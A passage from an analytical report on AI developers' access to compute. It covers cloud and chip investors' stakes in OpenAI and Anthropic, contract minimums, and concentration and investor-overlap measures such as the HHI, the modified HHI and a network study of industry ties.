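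The April change mainly affected where OpenAI could sell, since it had already been free to buy compute elsewhere for six months. By then it had deals with both Amazon's and Google's clouds, according to *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026).

OpenAI's compute grew about four and a half times during 2025, the year its exclusive arrangement with Microsoft broke down. The growth had many causes, but it shows that a developer can expand quickly without an exclusive investor.

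Microsoft is still a very large supplier to OpenAI. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Microsoft earned $10 billion from OpenAI in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of its revenue. That share is large enough that Microsoft must disclose OpenAI as a major customer. If the whole $10 billion paid for compute at $1.50 per H100e-hour, it would have rented about 3 million H100e for the whole quarter. The true number is probably lower, because the $10 billion may include OpenAI's revenue-share payments.

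For comparison, OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, an average of $12.5 billion a quarter. So Microsoft may still be supplying more than half of OpenAI's compute, but the $250 billion contract is enough to explain that without the shareholding.

### Amazon and Google in Anthropic

Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic between 2023 and 2025. In April 2026, Amazon said it would invest another $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion more if certain "commercial milestones" were met. At the same time, Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years and secured "up to" 5 GW of capacity, mostly on Amazon's Trainium chips.

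The 5 GW is far more than Anthropic's minimum payments would cover. At Trainium2's efficiency, 5 GW would power about 3.8 million H100e, which would cost roughly $50 billion a year at $1.50 per H100e-hour. Anthropic's minimum payments average $11 billion a year. Even if Amazon charged half that hourly price, they would cover less than half of the 5 GW. Newer Trainium chips should do more work per watt, so the full 5 GW would provide more H100e.

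Accounts differ on whether Anthropic or Amazon must meet the milestones that release the money. Zinner describes $15 billion of the new money as available in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic meets milestones for compute capacity. capefearadvisors, working from Amazon's quarterly report, describes a credit facility that opens as Amazon meets milestones for delivering compute, plus an option for Amazon to invest up to $5 billion more. The sums agree, since $15 billion and $5 billion make up the announced $20 billion.

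If Amazon releases the money only after it delivers compute, a $5 billion payment would be good evidence that it had already delivered a block of capacity, but weak evidence about the next block. A delay at Amazon's data centres would also leave Anthropic with both fewer chips and less of Amazon's money to rent chips elsewhere.

Outsiders can look for these payments in Amazon's accounts. In October, EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) reported that Amazon's quarterly filing listed $18 billion invested in Anthropic, up from $13 billion by April. The $5 billion increase could equally be one step of the facility or the $5 billion option, and only the facility depends on milestones.

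Google's funding for Anthropic depends partly on Anthropic's revenue. According to Zinner, Google agreed in March 2026 to buy about $10 billion of non-voting shares and to provide up to $20 billion more, which Anthropic can request until December 2030. The further money depends on conditions in certain compute agreements with third parties and on Anthropic's revenue over the previous 12 months. Google can defer the part tied to revenue. It can also reduce the total by up to $10 billion by buying shares alongside the public offering. Anthropic says it has exceeded such revenue targets before and had drawn none of the money by the end of June.

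Google's funding for Anthropic carries a revenue condition. If Anthropic's sales fell short, Google could hold back funding in the same months that Anthropic had less of its own cash to pay for compute.

These investments also pay for a much smaller part of Anthropic's compute than they once did. In 2023 Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion, and Anthropic promised to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud. Amazon's past investments and everything it offered in April 2026 total $33 billion, 30% of the $110 billion minimum that Anthropic now owes Amazon. The $30 billion in Google's March agreement is about a quarter of Google's $121.3 billion minimum. Anthropic has to get the rest from customers, lenders and other investors, so its access to compute now depends more on its own growth than on its cloud investors.

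### Nvidia's $100 billion letter

In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent for OpenAI to deploy at least 10 GW of Nvidia systems. Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages as each gigawatt was installed. A letter of intent usually doesn't bind either company to the deal.

Early in 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the $100 billion was "never a commitment", though news reports had often treated it as one. Nvidia put $30 billion into OpenAI's funding round that February instead.

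Even the full sum would have paid for only part of the compute. The letter implied about $10 billion per gigawatt. SpaceX's Colossus 2 site costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, and at that rate OpenAI would have had to find roughly three-quarters of the money elsewhere. Nvidia also doesn't own most of the data centres that use its chips. It can give a customer priority for chips, but the customer still needs a building, power and usually a cloud company to run the chips. Nvidia said after the announcement that it would give all its customers the same priority, whether or not it held a stake in them.

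An analyst who added 10 GW to OpenAI's forecast in September 2025 because of the letter would have counted capacity without firm funding. The analyst would also have counted much of it twice, because OpenAI planned to put Nvidia chips in data centres that Oracle and others had already agreed to build.

### Reasons to expect better access

A cloud company with a stake in a developer can lose money if the developer runs short of chips. Anthropic's agreements cap Amazon's ownership at 12%, though Amazon can waive the cap. At the $965 billion valuation that Fortune (2026) reported in June, a 12% stake would be worth about $116 billion. A 10% fall in Anthropic's value would cost Amazon $11.6 billion, slightly more than an average year of Anthropic's minimum payments. If late chips could cause such a fall, the stake would roughly double Amazon's financial incentive to deliver on time.

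Cloud companies also earn money by selling the developer's models. EconoTimes reports that cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would therefore lose sales if Anthropic's models were unavailable. This gives them a reason mainly to supply compute for inference, because they can profit from running today's models without providing the chips to train the next one.

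A close partnership also gives the supplier early information about what a developer will need. According to the FTC, someone at one cloud company told colleagues that its partnership offered a "multi-year crystal ball" into future infrastructure needs. Data centres take years to plan and build, so a supplier that knows what a developer will need in 2028 is more likely to have it ready. This may be the most important advantage for training, because the largest runs need big, purpose-built clusters.

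Joint chip design strengthens the tie between a cloud company and a developer. Amazon says its chip engineers talk to Anthropic's almost daily and use feedback from Claude's training to shape future Trainium chips. Anthropic gets hardware that suits its models, and Amazon gets a large customer to prove that its chips can replace Nvidia's. One cloud company said in documents given to the FTC that it wanted to keep a leading developer from training only on a competitor's chips. A supplier with that aim has a reason to offer its own chips on generous terms even when Nvidia's are scarce.

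Joint design work also makes it harder for the developer to switch suppliers. Only Amazon's cloud rents out Trainium chips, and software written for them has to be changed to run on Nvidia's. If Amazon delivered the chips late, Anthropic could not easily move a training run designed for Trainium to another supplier. So joint design is good evidence of which chips a developer will use, but weaker evidence that it will have enough of them.

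### Reasons to doubt the signal

Cloud and chip companies often invest in developers that would have bought their compute anyway. OpenAI signed its first contract with Amazon, for $38 billion, in November 2025. Amazon didn't invest in OpenAI until February 2026, when they added $100 billion to the contract. The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic* puts that investment at $50 billion. The investment may explain some of the extra $100 billion, but it can't explain the original contract.

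When an investor backs competing developers, its stakes may be little help in predicting which one will get compute. Amazon, for example, agreed to fund both OpenAI and Anthropic within about two months. If it has too few Trainium chips for both in 2027, its shareholdings give an outsider no clear reason to expect it to supply one before the other.

Cloud companies also want chips for their own models. The FTC quotes one that saw partnerships as a "bridge" until its own model became competitive. Another wrote that it risked little by building for its partner, because it could resell the capacity or use it internally if the partner ran out of money. Having other uses for the chips makes a cloud company more willing to build, but it also means the company would lose little by taking them back from a developer in trouble.

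A cloud or chip company that invests in an AI developer has little formal obligation to put that developer first. Owning shares doesn't by itself require the company to supply the developer with chips.

Companies with no known stake in a developer also supply a lot of compute, even to rivals. About half of Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026 appears to have gone to SpaceX, which trains competing models. A forecast based only on Anthropic's cloud investors would have missed that half. Oracle and CoreWeave account for about 45% of OpenAI's known contracts by value, but neither has a known stake in OpenAI. CoreWeave instead gave OpenAI shares in CoreWeave.

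Suppliers rent to rivals because idle chips lose value quickly and a large customer can pay immediately. These arrangements may be less durable than those with an investor, as SpaceX's short notice period suggests. But an analyst can account for the notice period, which is a contract term, without knowing who owns a stake in whom.

### Smaller and Chinese developers

OpenAI and Anthropic are such large customers that suppliers would compete for them even without a stake. Smaller developers should be a better test of whether investment brings compute, because they have less money of their own and an investor could make more difference.

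| Developer | Strategic investor | Main known source of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Alphabet and Nvidia, reportedly | Google's TPUs |
| Reflection AI | Nvidia | Nvidia chips and a rental from SpaceX |
| Mistral | Microsoft and Nvidia, among others | Rented cloud capacity and its own Nvidia cluster |
| Moonshot | Alibaba | Partly Alibaba's cloud |
| DeepSeek | None when it trained its V3 model | Chips bought by its parent, a hedge fund |

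Safe Superintelligence, a research company co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, best fits the claim that investment brings compute with it. In April 2025 Google Cloud announced that it would supply the company with TPUs, and Reuters reported within days that Alphabet had invested. Safe Superintelligence had no product to sell, so its revenue could not have made it an attractive customer. But it had raised about $3 billion from investors, most of them ordinary venture funds. At $1.50 per H100e-hour, that would rent about 228,000 H100e for a year if spent on nothing else. The company could therefore pay for a lot of compute, and Alphabet's investment may have resulted from the TPU deal rather than led to it.

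Reflection AI illustrates how a chip company's money differs from a cloud company's. Nvidia led its $2 billion funding round in October 2025, but Reflection later turned to SpaceX for computing capacity. Nvidia's investment helped Reflection pay for chips, and perhaps obtain them, but did not provide a place to run them. An analyst who looked only at Reflection's investors would have correctly guessed that it would use Nvidia chips, but not that SpaceX would supply the capacity.

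Mistral, a French developer, received about €15 million from Microsoft in 2024, along with access to Azure. That investment is too small to be much evidence about training at the frontier. Mistral has since planned its own cluster in France with 18,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. If each counts the same as a GB200, the cluster amounts to about 46,000 H100e, half of what a developer would need to match Grok 4's training run in 90 days. Nvidia was already a Mistral shareholder, but it sells the same chips to companies in which it has no stake.

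Moonshot, the Chinese maker of the Kimi models, has the most direct link between investment and compute. Alibaba bought about 36% of it in 2024 for roughly $800 million, reportedly paying part of that in credits that Moonshot could use only on Alibaba's cloud. With the whole $800 million, Moonshot could rent about 61,000 H100e for a year at $1.50 an hour each, though prices in China may differ.

However, Alibaba's chip supply limits how much compute it can provide. American export controls restrict sales of the best chips to China, and all Chinese companies together owned roughly a million H100e at the end of 2025, about as many as Meta Superintelligence Labs alone was using. A Chinese developer's access to compute depends at least as much on its investor's chip supply as on the investor's willingness to share it.

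DeepSeek is the clearest case of a developer that managed without a cloud or chip investor. Its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100s before the export controls began. DeepSeek reported that the final training of V3, released in December 2024, took less than two months on 2,048 H800 chips. The H800 matches the H100 in rated speed, so the run used about 2,000 H100e. This excludes earlier experiments, which probably used far more compute in total. DeepSeek's success shows that a rich parent can replace a strategic investor at that scale, but not that one could pay for a run on 500,000 H100e.

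None of these five cases is known to have produced a cluster as large as those the leading developers use. They are much better evidence about how a smaller company gets started than about who can train at the frontier in 2027.

### How much weight the cases can bear

In all eight pairs of cloud investor and developer that appear above or in Anthropic's contracts, the developer has obtained at least some computing capacity, or a right to it, from the investor. The pairs are Microsoft with OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral; Amazon with Anthropic and OpenAI; Google with Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence; and Alibaba with Moonshot.

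Eight successes out of eight is still compatible with a true rate as low as 63%, by the usual 95% confidence interval for a proportion. The real uncertainty is wider, because the calculation assumes eight independent cases drawn at random. Three of the pairs involve Microsoft, and all eight are known because the companies announced deals or journalists thought them worth reporting.

The record also counts "some capacity" as a success, which could mean a few thousand chips for serving customers, far fewer than a frontier training run needs. And a high success rate among developers with strategic investors is hard to interpret without the rate among similar developers that lack them. OpenAI's contracts with Oracle and Anthropic's with SpaceX suggest that the rate without such investors may also be high among developers that can pay.

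Suppose an analyst gives a developer a 50% chance of having enough compute for a particular training run, then learns that a cloud company has invested in it. If such investments are twice as common among developers that get enough compute as among those that don't, the chance rises to 67%. If they are only 1.2 times as common, it rises to 55%. The cases here include too few known failures to show which ratio is closer.

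Inflection AI stands out as a failure even though its investors helped it get chips. In June 2023 it raised $1.3 billion from a group that included Microsoft and Nvidia, and it was building a cluster of 22,000 H100s. Nine months later, Microsoft hired its chief executive and much of its staff, and Inflection gave up competing at the frontier. The FTC also mentions similar deals in which Amazon hired leaders from Adept, and Google from Character.ai. A strategic investor may prefer to hire a developer's staff instead of supplying the developer with compute.

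Investments are most informative when an analyst knows little else. For a start-up that has published no contracts, an investment from Google makes TPUs a likely source of compute, and one from Nvidia makes it more likely that the start-up can pay for Nvidia chips. For Anthropic, whose minimum payments and exit clauses are largely public, the investments add little to what is known from the contracts. Adding capacity to a forecast because Amazon is a shareholder would count the Amazon contract twice. A safer forecast leaves the amount unchanged and, at most, raises the probability of timely delivery by a few percentage points.

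A better test would compare developers that have strategic investors with developers of similar size and funding that don't. It would look at how long they waited for chips, what they paid and how often deliveries were late. Cloud companies hold those records. The FTC has the legal power to request them, but in its 2024 study it asked only about the three partnerships.

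## What do measures of concentration and investor overlap show?

Contracts and investments tie each developer to many companies, and analysts often summarize those ties in a single number. It may measure how heavily one developer relies on a few suppliers, how concentrated a market is, or how many investors two developers share. These numbers are easy to calculate, but they depend on what the analyst counts, and few published ones are based on compute.

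### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of squared shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A developer that buys everything from one supplier has an HHI of 1. With four equal suppliers, the HHI is 4 × 0.25², or 0.25. Squaring the shares gives large ones more weight, so a supplier with half the business adds 0.25 and one with 5% adds 0.0025. Competition authorities usually write the shares in percent, which multiplies the result by 10,000.

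The reciprocal, 1 ÷ HHI, is the effective number of suppliers, meaning how many suppliers with equal shares would produce the same HHI. If a developer buys 80% of its compute from one company and 5% from each of four others, its HHI is 0.65 and its effective number of suppliers is about 1.5, although it has five.

Analysts calculate the HHI both for a whole market and for a single buyer's suppliers, and the results can be very different. In a market of ten equal-sized cloud companies, the HHI is 0.1, but a developer that rents from only one of them has an HHI of 1. The developer's HHI is a better guide to how much compute it would lose if a supplier failed, while the market's HHI is a guide to how many other companies it could then turn to.

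### How concentrated are Anthropic's suppliers?

Anthropic's three minimum commitments total $276.2 billion, as Sean reports. Google's $121.3 billion is 43.9% of that, Amazon's $110.0 billion is 39.8%, and Microsoft's $44.9 billion is 16.3%:

0.439² + 0.398² + 0.163² ≈ 0.38

The effective number of suppliers is about 2.65. The Google and Amazon minimums are the same in Anthropic's final prospectus, according to Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026).

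These minimums are only about half of the $567 billion that Forlini gives as the upper end of Anthropic's compute plans. The result changes a good deal when other spending goes in:

| What the analyst counts | HHI | Effective suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Three minimums | 0.38 | 2.65 |
| Minimums plus the $15–28 billion that SpaceX and Anthropic can no longer avoid | 0.32–0.34 | 2.9–3.1 |
| Minimums plus SpaceX's maximum of $120.5 billion | 0.28 | 3.6 |
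| Minimums plus $125–150 billion of later TPU capacity, if Google supplied it all | 0.46–0.48 | 2.1–2.2 |
| Actual spending, third quarter of 2026 | 0.26–0.50 | 2.0–3.9 |

Anthropic looks most diversified when the analyst counts the SpaceX agreements at their full headline value, but either company can end them on 90 days' notice from early 2027. The HHI gives a dollar of cancellable capacity the same weight as a dollar of firm capacity.

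The last row is a range because Anthropic hasn't published its quarterly spending by supplier. About $5.0 billion of the $9.9 billion, or 50.5%, appears to have gone to SpaceX. That share alone adds 0.26 to the index. The rest would add almost nothing if it were split among many tiny suppliers, and would bring the index to 0.50 if it all went to one. An analyst who knows only the largest share can always bound the index this way.

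OpenAI's known contracts, worth about $710 billion, give an HHI of 0.34 and 2.9 effective suppliers. Its current compute may be much less diversified, because Oracle still has much of its contract to deliver. Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI in the quarter to September 2026 was about 80% of OpenAI's planned average spending on compute. If all of that revenue was for compute, OpenAI had at most 1.6 effective suppliers. If Microsoft received only half of OpenAI's compute spending, the number was between 2 and 4.

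### Shared chips and factories

Cloud companies that compete with each other often buy from the same chip designers, which in turn use the same factories. Nvidia designed most of the AI compute at every American hyperscaler except Google, by Epoch AI's estimate. TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, including those that Nvidia's competitors design. Effective numbers therefore fall as the analyst moves from clouds to chips to factories:

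| Whose shares the analyst squares | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud suppliers, by contract value | 2.65 | 2.9 |
| Chip designers, by computing power at the end of 2025 | 2.0–2.8 | About 1 |
| Chip manufacturers | About 1 | About 1 |

Anthropic's figure for chip designers is based on Epoch AI's assumption that Amazon's Trainium2 provided about 46% of Anthropic's computing power and that Nvidia chips and Google's TPUs provided the rest. The figure is 2.0 if either Nvidia or Google supplied all of the remainder and 2.8 if they supplied equal amounts. Anthropic's reliance on Nvidia has probably grown since then, because SpaceX's data centres run on Nvidia chips. Nearly all of OpenAI's chips in 2025 were Nvidia's, so its contracts with four clouds gave it little protection against a problem at Nvidia.

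Shared risks can make compute much less dependable, even for a developer that uses several clouds. Suppose each of three clouds has a 10% chance of delivering late. If the delays are independent, the chance that all three are late is 0.1³, or 0.1%. Suppose instead that there is a 5% chance of a chip shortage that delays all three, and that each cloud also has an independent 5.3% chance of being late for its own reasons. Each cloud still has about a 10% chance of being late, but the chance that all three are late rises to just over 5%, about 50 times what it was.

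A long stoppage at TSMC would reduce every developer's compute but might not change their ranking. A problem confined to Nvidia would hurt OpenAI much more than Google DeepMind, which relies mainly on TPUs. Chip designers therefore matter more for forecasting which developers will have the most compute, and factories for forecasting how much they will have.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured concentration at each stage of this supply chain. TSMC does about 90% of the advanced packaging that joins processors to memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Three companies make all the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside AI processors. Earlier in the chain, China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some electronics.

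Akimitsu argues that the danger with these inputs is losing the supply, since a higher price would barely matter. When an input's price rises, the product's cost rises by roughly the same percentage multiplied by the input's share of that cost. If gallium made up 0.1% of the cost of a chip, a tenfold increase in its price would raise the chip's cost by only 0.9%. But a manufacturer that couldn't get any gallium couldn't make the chip. China began to require export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024.

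Other countries could replace some of this supply, though slowly. Producers recover gallium as a by-product of refining alumina, the raw material for aluminium. Western companies refine about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it. To do so, they would need new equipment but no new mines. This potential supply matters for a forecast several years ahead, but it would do little for a training run due next summer.

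### Published indices of market concentration

Akimitsu puts each stage on the 10,000-point scale, using data as of July 2026. The effective numbers in the last column are the reciprocals:

| Stage | What Akimitsu counts | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developers | Frontier models that each organisation released in 2025 | About 490 | 20 |
| Model use | Each provider's share of use on OpenRouter, 20 July 2026 | 1,149 | 8.7 |
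| Cloud | Each company's share of cloud infrastructure revenue, 2025 | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Suppliers' market shares, 2025 | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC's share, 2025 | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Gallium | Countries' shares of production, 2025 | 9,804 | 1.02 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet machines | ASML is the only supplier | About 10,000 | 1 |

American competition authorities treat a market as highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800, a threshold they lowered in 2023 from 2,500. The model and cloud markets are below it, and the chip and mineral markets are far above. Akimitsu concludes that the debate about competition in AI has focused on the least concentrated part of the industry. The difference in concentration is probably real, since nobody disputes that ASML has no competitor, but the low figures for models and clouds are a poor guide to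 who controls training compute.

The cloud index covers all revenue from cloud infrastructure, including storage and ordinary business software that needs no AI chips. It leaves out Meta's fleet because Meta isn't a major seller of cloud services. Akimitsu calls the figure a proxy for installed capacity. The figure is also a minimum, because Akimitsu squares the shares only of companies named in the source and treats the rest of the market as many very small companies.

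The figure of 490 for developers is an even less direct measure of compute, because each release counts once, whether the developer trained the model on 2,000 chips or 200,000. Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models in the 2025 sample and American ones released 68, yet Chinese companies owned only a little over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of that year. The index is a reasonable measure of how many organisations produce competitive models, but it doesn't show that twenty developers have similar access to chips.

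The data on model use come from OpenRouter, a service through which software developers send requests to many companies' models. Its customers choose a model for each request, so they may be more willing to switch than the average user. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026, but nobody has shown that this share holds for AI use in general.

An index based on compute gives a different result. If the five leading developers are treated as the whole market, their estimated fleets at the end of 2025 give an HHI of about 2,200, above the American threshold. But five companies score at least 2,000 even when they are equal in size, so the result mostly reflects the decision to count only five. When their shares are calculated from all the compute running worldwide, about 16 million H100e, the same five contribute only about 330 points.

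The index for the five developers was almost identical a year earlier, at about 2,190. Over that year, OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind, Anthropic overtook Meta Superintelligence Labs, and the total fleet more than quadrupled. The HHI sums squared shares regardless of who holds them, so it can stay the same even when the ranking changes. It is therefore suitable for competition policy but not much help in predicting which developer will be able to train a large model.

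### Investor overlap

Investor overlap is the extent to which the same investors finance two developers. It could affect the developers' access to compute, because shared investors might discourage them from competing for the same chips, or those investors might run short of money and stop funding both at once.

The simplest measure divides the number of shared investors by the number of all investors in either company. It is 0 when the two have no investor in common and 1 when their lists are identical. 정 (2026), in *앤트로픽 '몸값' 2조달러 기대…지분 1%만 가져도 27조원*, relays counts that the *New York Times* took from the data company PitchBook. Anthropic had a little over 300 investors, OpenAI had about 230, and at least 95 had invested in both:

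95 ÷ (300 + 230 − 95) ≈ 0.22

The shared investors include Sequoia Capital, Founders Fund, Coatue and Altimeter. Venture firms used to avoid backing two direct competitors because of the conflict of interest, so this much overlap would once have been unusual. About 41% of OpenAI's investors had also invested in Anthropic, while about 32% of Anthropic's had invested in OpenAI.

Counting investors gives a small fund the same weight as Amazon. For example, the known cloud and chip companies with stakes in OpenAI are Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. All three have also invested in Anthropic, as have Google, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC, so the overlap is three out of eight, or 0.38. Without the last four, it would be three out of four, or 0.75. Yet those four could have bought less than 1.5% of Anthropic's shares in its recent $26 billion placement, because Google took about $10 billion, which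 left at most $16 billion for everyone else.

Weighting investors by money avoids this. For each investor, the analyst calculates its share of all the money that each developer has raised, takes the smaller of the two shares, and adds up the results:

Overlap = Σ min(aᵢ, bᵢ)

Here aᵢ is investor i's share of the money in Anthropic and bᵢ is its share of the money in OpenAI. Amazon has put about $18 billion into Anthropic, which had raised over $130 billion by September, so its share is about 14%. Its announced $50 billion would be about 28% of the $180 billion or more that OpenAI had raised. Amazon therefore adds 0.14, the smaller share, to the overlap. It would add less if it had paid OpenAI less than about $25 billion so far.

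Google had put about $23 billion into Anthropic before the share offering, or 18% of the total, and has no known stake in OpenAI. That 18% has no counterpart in OpenAI's funding, so the overlap can't exceed 0.82. The range of 0.14 to 0.82 can't be narrowed further because most of the other shared investors haven't published how much they put into each company. Many also bought their shares from employees or earlier investors, so the developers never received that money.

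Ownership shares would give yet another result. Lichtenberg reports that Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic after the offering and Google 13.4%. Amazon also holds convertible notes, which would raise its stake to 23.6% if it could convert them all. A 12% ceiling currently prevents that, but it restricts only conversion, so Amazon can own more than 12% through shares it already has. An analyst has to decide whether to count the notes before calculating any overlap.

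Venture investors' stakes are much smaller. Lightspeed and Iconiq, which led major funding rounds for Anthropic, each own 1% to 2% of the company, according to 정. By comparison, Accel owned 11.4% of Facebook before its public offering. AI developers can therefore have many investors in common but very little shared ownership. For forecasting compute, how much money investors provide matters more than who they are.

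### The modified HHI and non-voting shares

Economists who study common ownership ask how shared investors affect competition. In the standard theory, a company's managers try to maximise its profit. But an investor with stakes in two competitors gains when both make money, and loses when one cuts prices to take business from the other. If that investor can influence the managers, they may compete less hard.

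O'Brien and Salop (2000), in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership*, turned this idea into a modified HHI (MHHI):

MHHI = Σⱼ Σₖ sⱼ sₖ λⱼₖ, where λⱼₖ = (Σᵢ γᵢⱼ βᵢₖ) ÷ (Σᵢ γᵢⱼ βᵢⱼ)

The market shares of companies j and k are sⱼ and sₖ. Investor i has a share βᵢₖ of company k's profits and a share γᵢⱼ of the control of company j. The weight λⱼₖ is how much company j's managers value a dollar of profit at company k relative to a dollar of profit at company j, so it is 1 when j and k are the same company. When competitors have no investors in common, λⱼₖ is 0 for every pair of competitors, and the MHHI equals the ordinary HHI. In O'Brien and Salop's model, where companies compete by choosing how much to produce, a higher MHHI means a higher average markup over cost.

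Suppose two developers each have half of a market, so the HHI is 5,000. Each has its own founders, who own 80%, and the same outside investor owns 20% of both. Where the investor can vote, its control is also 20%:

λ = (0.2 × 0.2) ÷ (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.059

Each developer's managers then value a dollar of the rival's profit at about six cents. The result depends heavily on who can vote and on who owns the other 80%:

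| The investor's 20% stakes | The other 80% | MHHI |
|---|---|---|
| Voting at both developers | Founders | 5,294 |
| Voting at one developer only | Founders | 5,147 |
| Non-voting at both | Founders | 5,000 |
| Voting at both | Thousands of tiny shareholders | About 10,000 |

In the third row, the shared investor has no effect. In the last row, the investor is the only shareholder large enough to count, so the formula treats the two developers as one company. It is hard to believe that a 20% stake would have this effect, and critics of the MHHI often object to this result.

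Anthropic's case is close to the third row. Amazon and Google hold only non-voting Class N stock in Anthropic, whose registration statement describes the holders of that class as "primarily strategic business partners". For Anthropic's own decisions, γ is therefore zero for both companies, and the MHHI excludes their stakes, worth about $308 billion at the offering price.

The same stakes can still affect OpenAI's decisions. A company with votes at OpenAI and non-voting shares in Anthropic has a reason to use those votes to protect Anthropic's profits (the second row of the table). Microsoft is the obvious candidate, since it owns about 27% of OpenAI and an undisclosed part of Anthropic. Calculating the effect would require Microsoft's exact stake in Anthropic and its actual influence over OpenAI, and neither is public.

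The formula also fits Anthropic's structure poorly. A company that the founders control has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust elects most of the board. The special shares that give them this power carry no right to profits. If the trust had all the control and no financial interest, the numerator and denominator would both be zero and λ would be undefined. The model assumes that whoever controls a company wants profits, but Anthropic set up the trust to balance profit against other goals.

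Evidence that common ownership affects prices is mixed even in industries with much better data. In *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018) found that common ownership had raised American air fares by 3% to 7%. In *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry*, Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) traced that result to the market shares used in the MHHI rather than the ownership data. Nobody has run a comparable test on AI developers.

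Votes are probably the wrong measure of access to compute. Amazon can decide which customer gets its next Trainium chips without a vote at Anthropic. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that cloud providers may favour other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". These providers also see some of Anthropic's prices and terms through the marketplaces where they sell its models. A supplier with no shares in Anthropic could have the same power over deliveries, and its influence would also add nothing to the MHHI.

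### A network of reported ties

Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) mapped relationships across the AI industry in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. They started with 36 model developers and searched Google for news of each one's deals and partnerships, month by month from November 2022 to October 2026. They then used a language model to extract from more than 13,000 documents who was connected to whom, how, and in which direction.

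The raw data contain about 100,000 relationships. Cen and colleagues merged different names for the same organisation and removed people, competitors, public statements and ties that had ended. They also dropped organisations with fewer than three records, and counted repeated reports of the same kind of tie between the same pair in one month as one tie. This left 4,520 organisations and 37,472 ties.

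The language model seems to have extracted the ties accurately. Cen and colleagues checked 50 at random against the original pages and confirmed 45 in full. The sources for four others could no longer be checked, and one tie had the wrong status. This check can detect ties that the model recorded wrongly, but not ties that no document in the sample mentions.

Google has the most ties, followed by Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. But OpenAI ranks first on PageRank, which gives more weight to links from well-connected organisations, and Nvidia has the most organisations within two steps downstream of it.

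The fifteen best-connected organisations all belong to companies on the starting list of 36. TSMC, Oracle and CoreWeave weren't on that list, and none makes the top fifteen. Snowflake, a data-software company that was on it, ranks eighth. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of starting points skews the rankings. But TSMC ranks first on SpringRank, which uses the direction of an organisation's ties to estimate how far upstream it is. That measure is less sensitive to how often the press writes about a company, and its result here is more plausible.

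Cen and colleagues also calculated concentration for established ties between companies. In their table, a company's share is its share of all monthly ties, and the Gini coefficient runs from 0, when every company has the same number, to 1, when one company has them all:

| Type of tie | Companies | Gini | Share of the top 10% | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,677 | 0.835 | 80.0% | 0.020 | 51.0 |
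| Investment | 2,020 | 0.780 | 72.8% | 0.012 | 83.1 |
| Supply of goods or services | 1,705 | 0.831 | 79.2% | 0.025 | 39.7 |
| Compute and hardware | 740 | 0.881 | 85.5% | 0.054 | 18.4 |
| Data | 559 | 0.764 | 71.1% | 0.026 | 38.2 |
| Models | 1,204 | 0.873 | 84.6% | 0.036 | 27.6 |

Compute and hardware have the highest HHI, which fits Akimitsu's finding that concentration is greater further upstream. But that HHI, 0.054, is far too low to describe the market for chips. It corresponds to about 18 companies with equal shares, while by Akimitsu's figures a single company supplies about 86% of AI accelerators, which alone gives an HHI of at least 0.74.

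Part of the gap comes from the method, which appears to count each tie towards both of the companies it connects. If one company sold chips to 100 equal customers and nobody else sold any, the seller would have half of the total and each customer would have 0.5%. The HHI would be about 0.25, even though the seller had a monopoly.

It's also unclear from the table whether concentration is rising. Cen and colleagues conclude that it is, because the Gini coefficient and the share of the top 10% have generally increased since late 2023. But the effective number of companies has also increased, which means the HHI has fallen. Both can happen when many small companies enter. Suppose ten equal companies have all the ties, and then 90 newcomers take a tenth of the ties, split equally. The Gini coefficient rises from 0 to 0.8 because most companies now have very few ties, while the effective number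 rises from 10 to about 12 because the original ten have a smaller share.

### Communities and loops

Cen and colleagues used an algorithm to sort the network into communities, whose members have more ties with each other than chance would predict. OpenAI is in a community with Microsoft, AMD, Oracle and SoftBank. Anthropic is in one with Amazon, Salesforce and Palantir, and DeepSeek is in one with Alibaba and Huawei. These boundaries are loose, with about 55% of ties crossing them. In the compute and hardware network, Nvidia has more than three times as many neighbours in other communities as any other company, which is consistent with the evidence that most clouds depend on it.

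The algorithm puts Google in a different community from Anthropic, although Anthropic owes Google the largest of its three minimums. Google has so many other ties that one enormous contract doesn't put the two in the same community. Someone who used the communities to guess where Anthropic gets its compute would find Amazon but miss Google.

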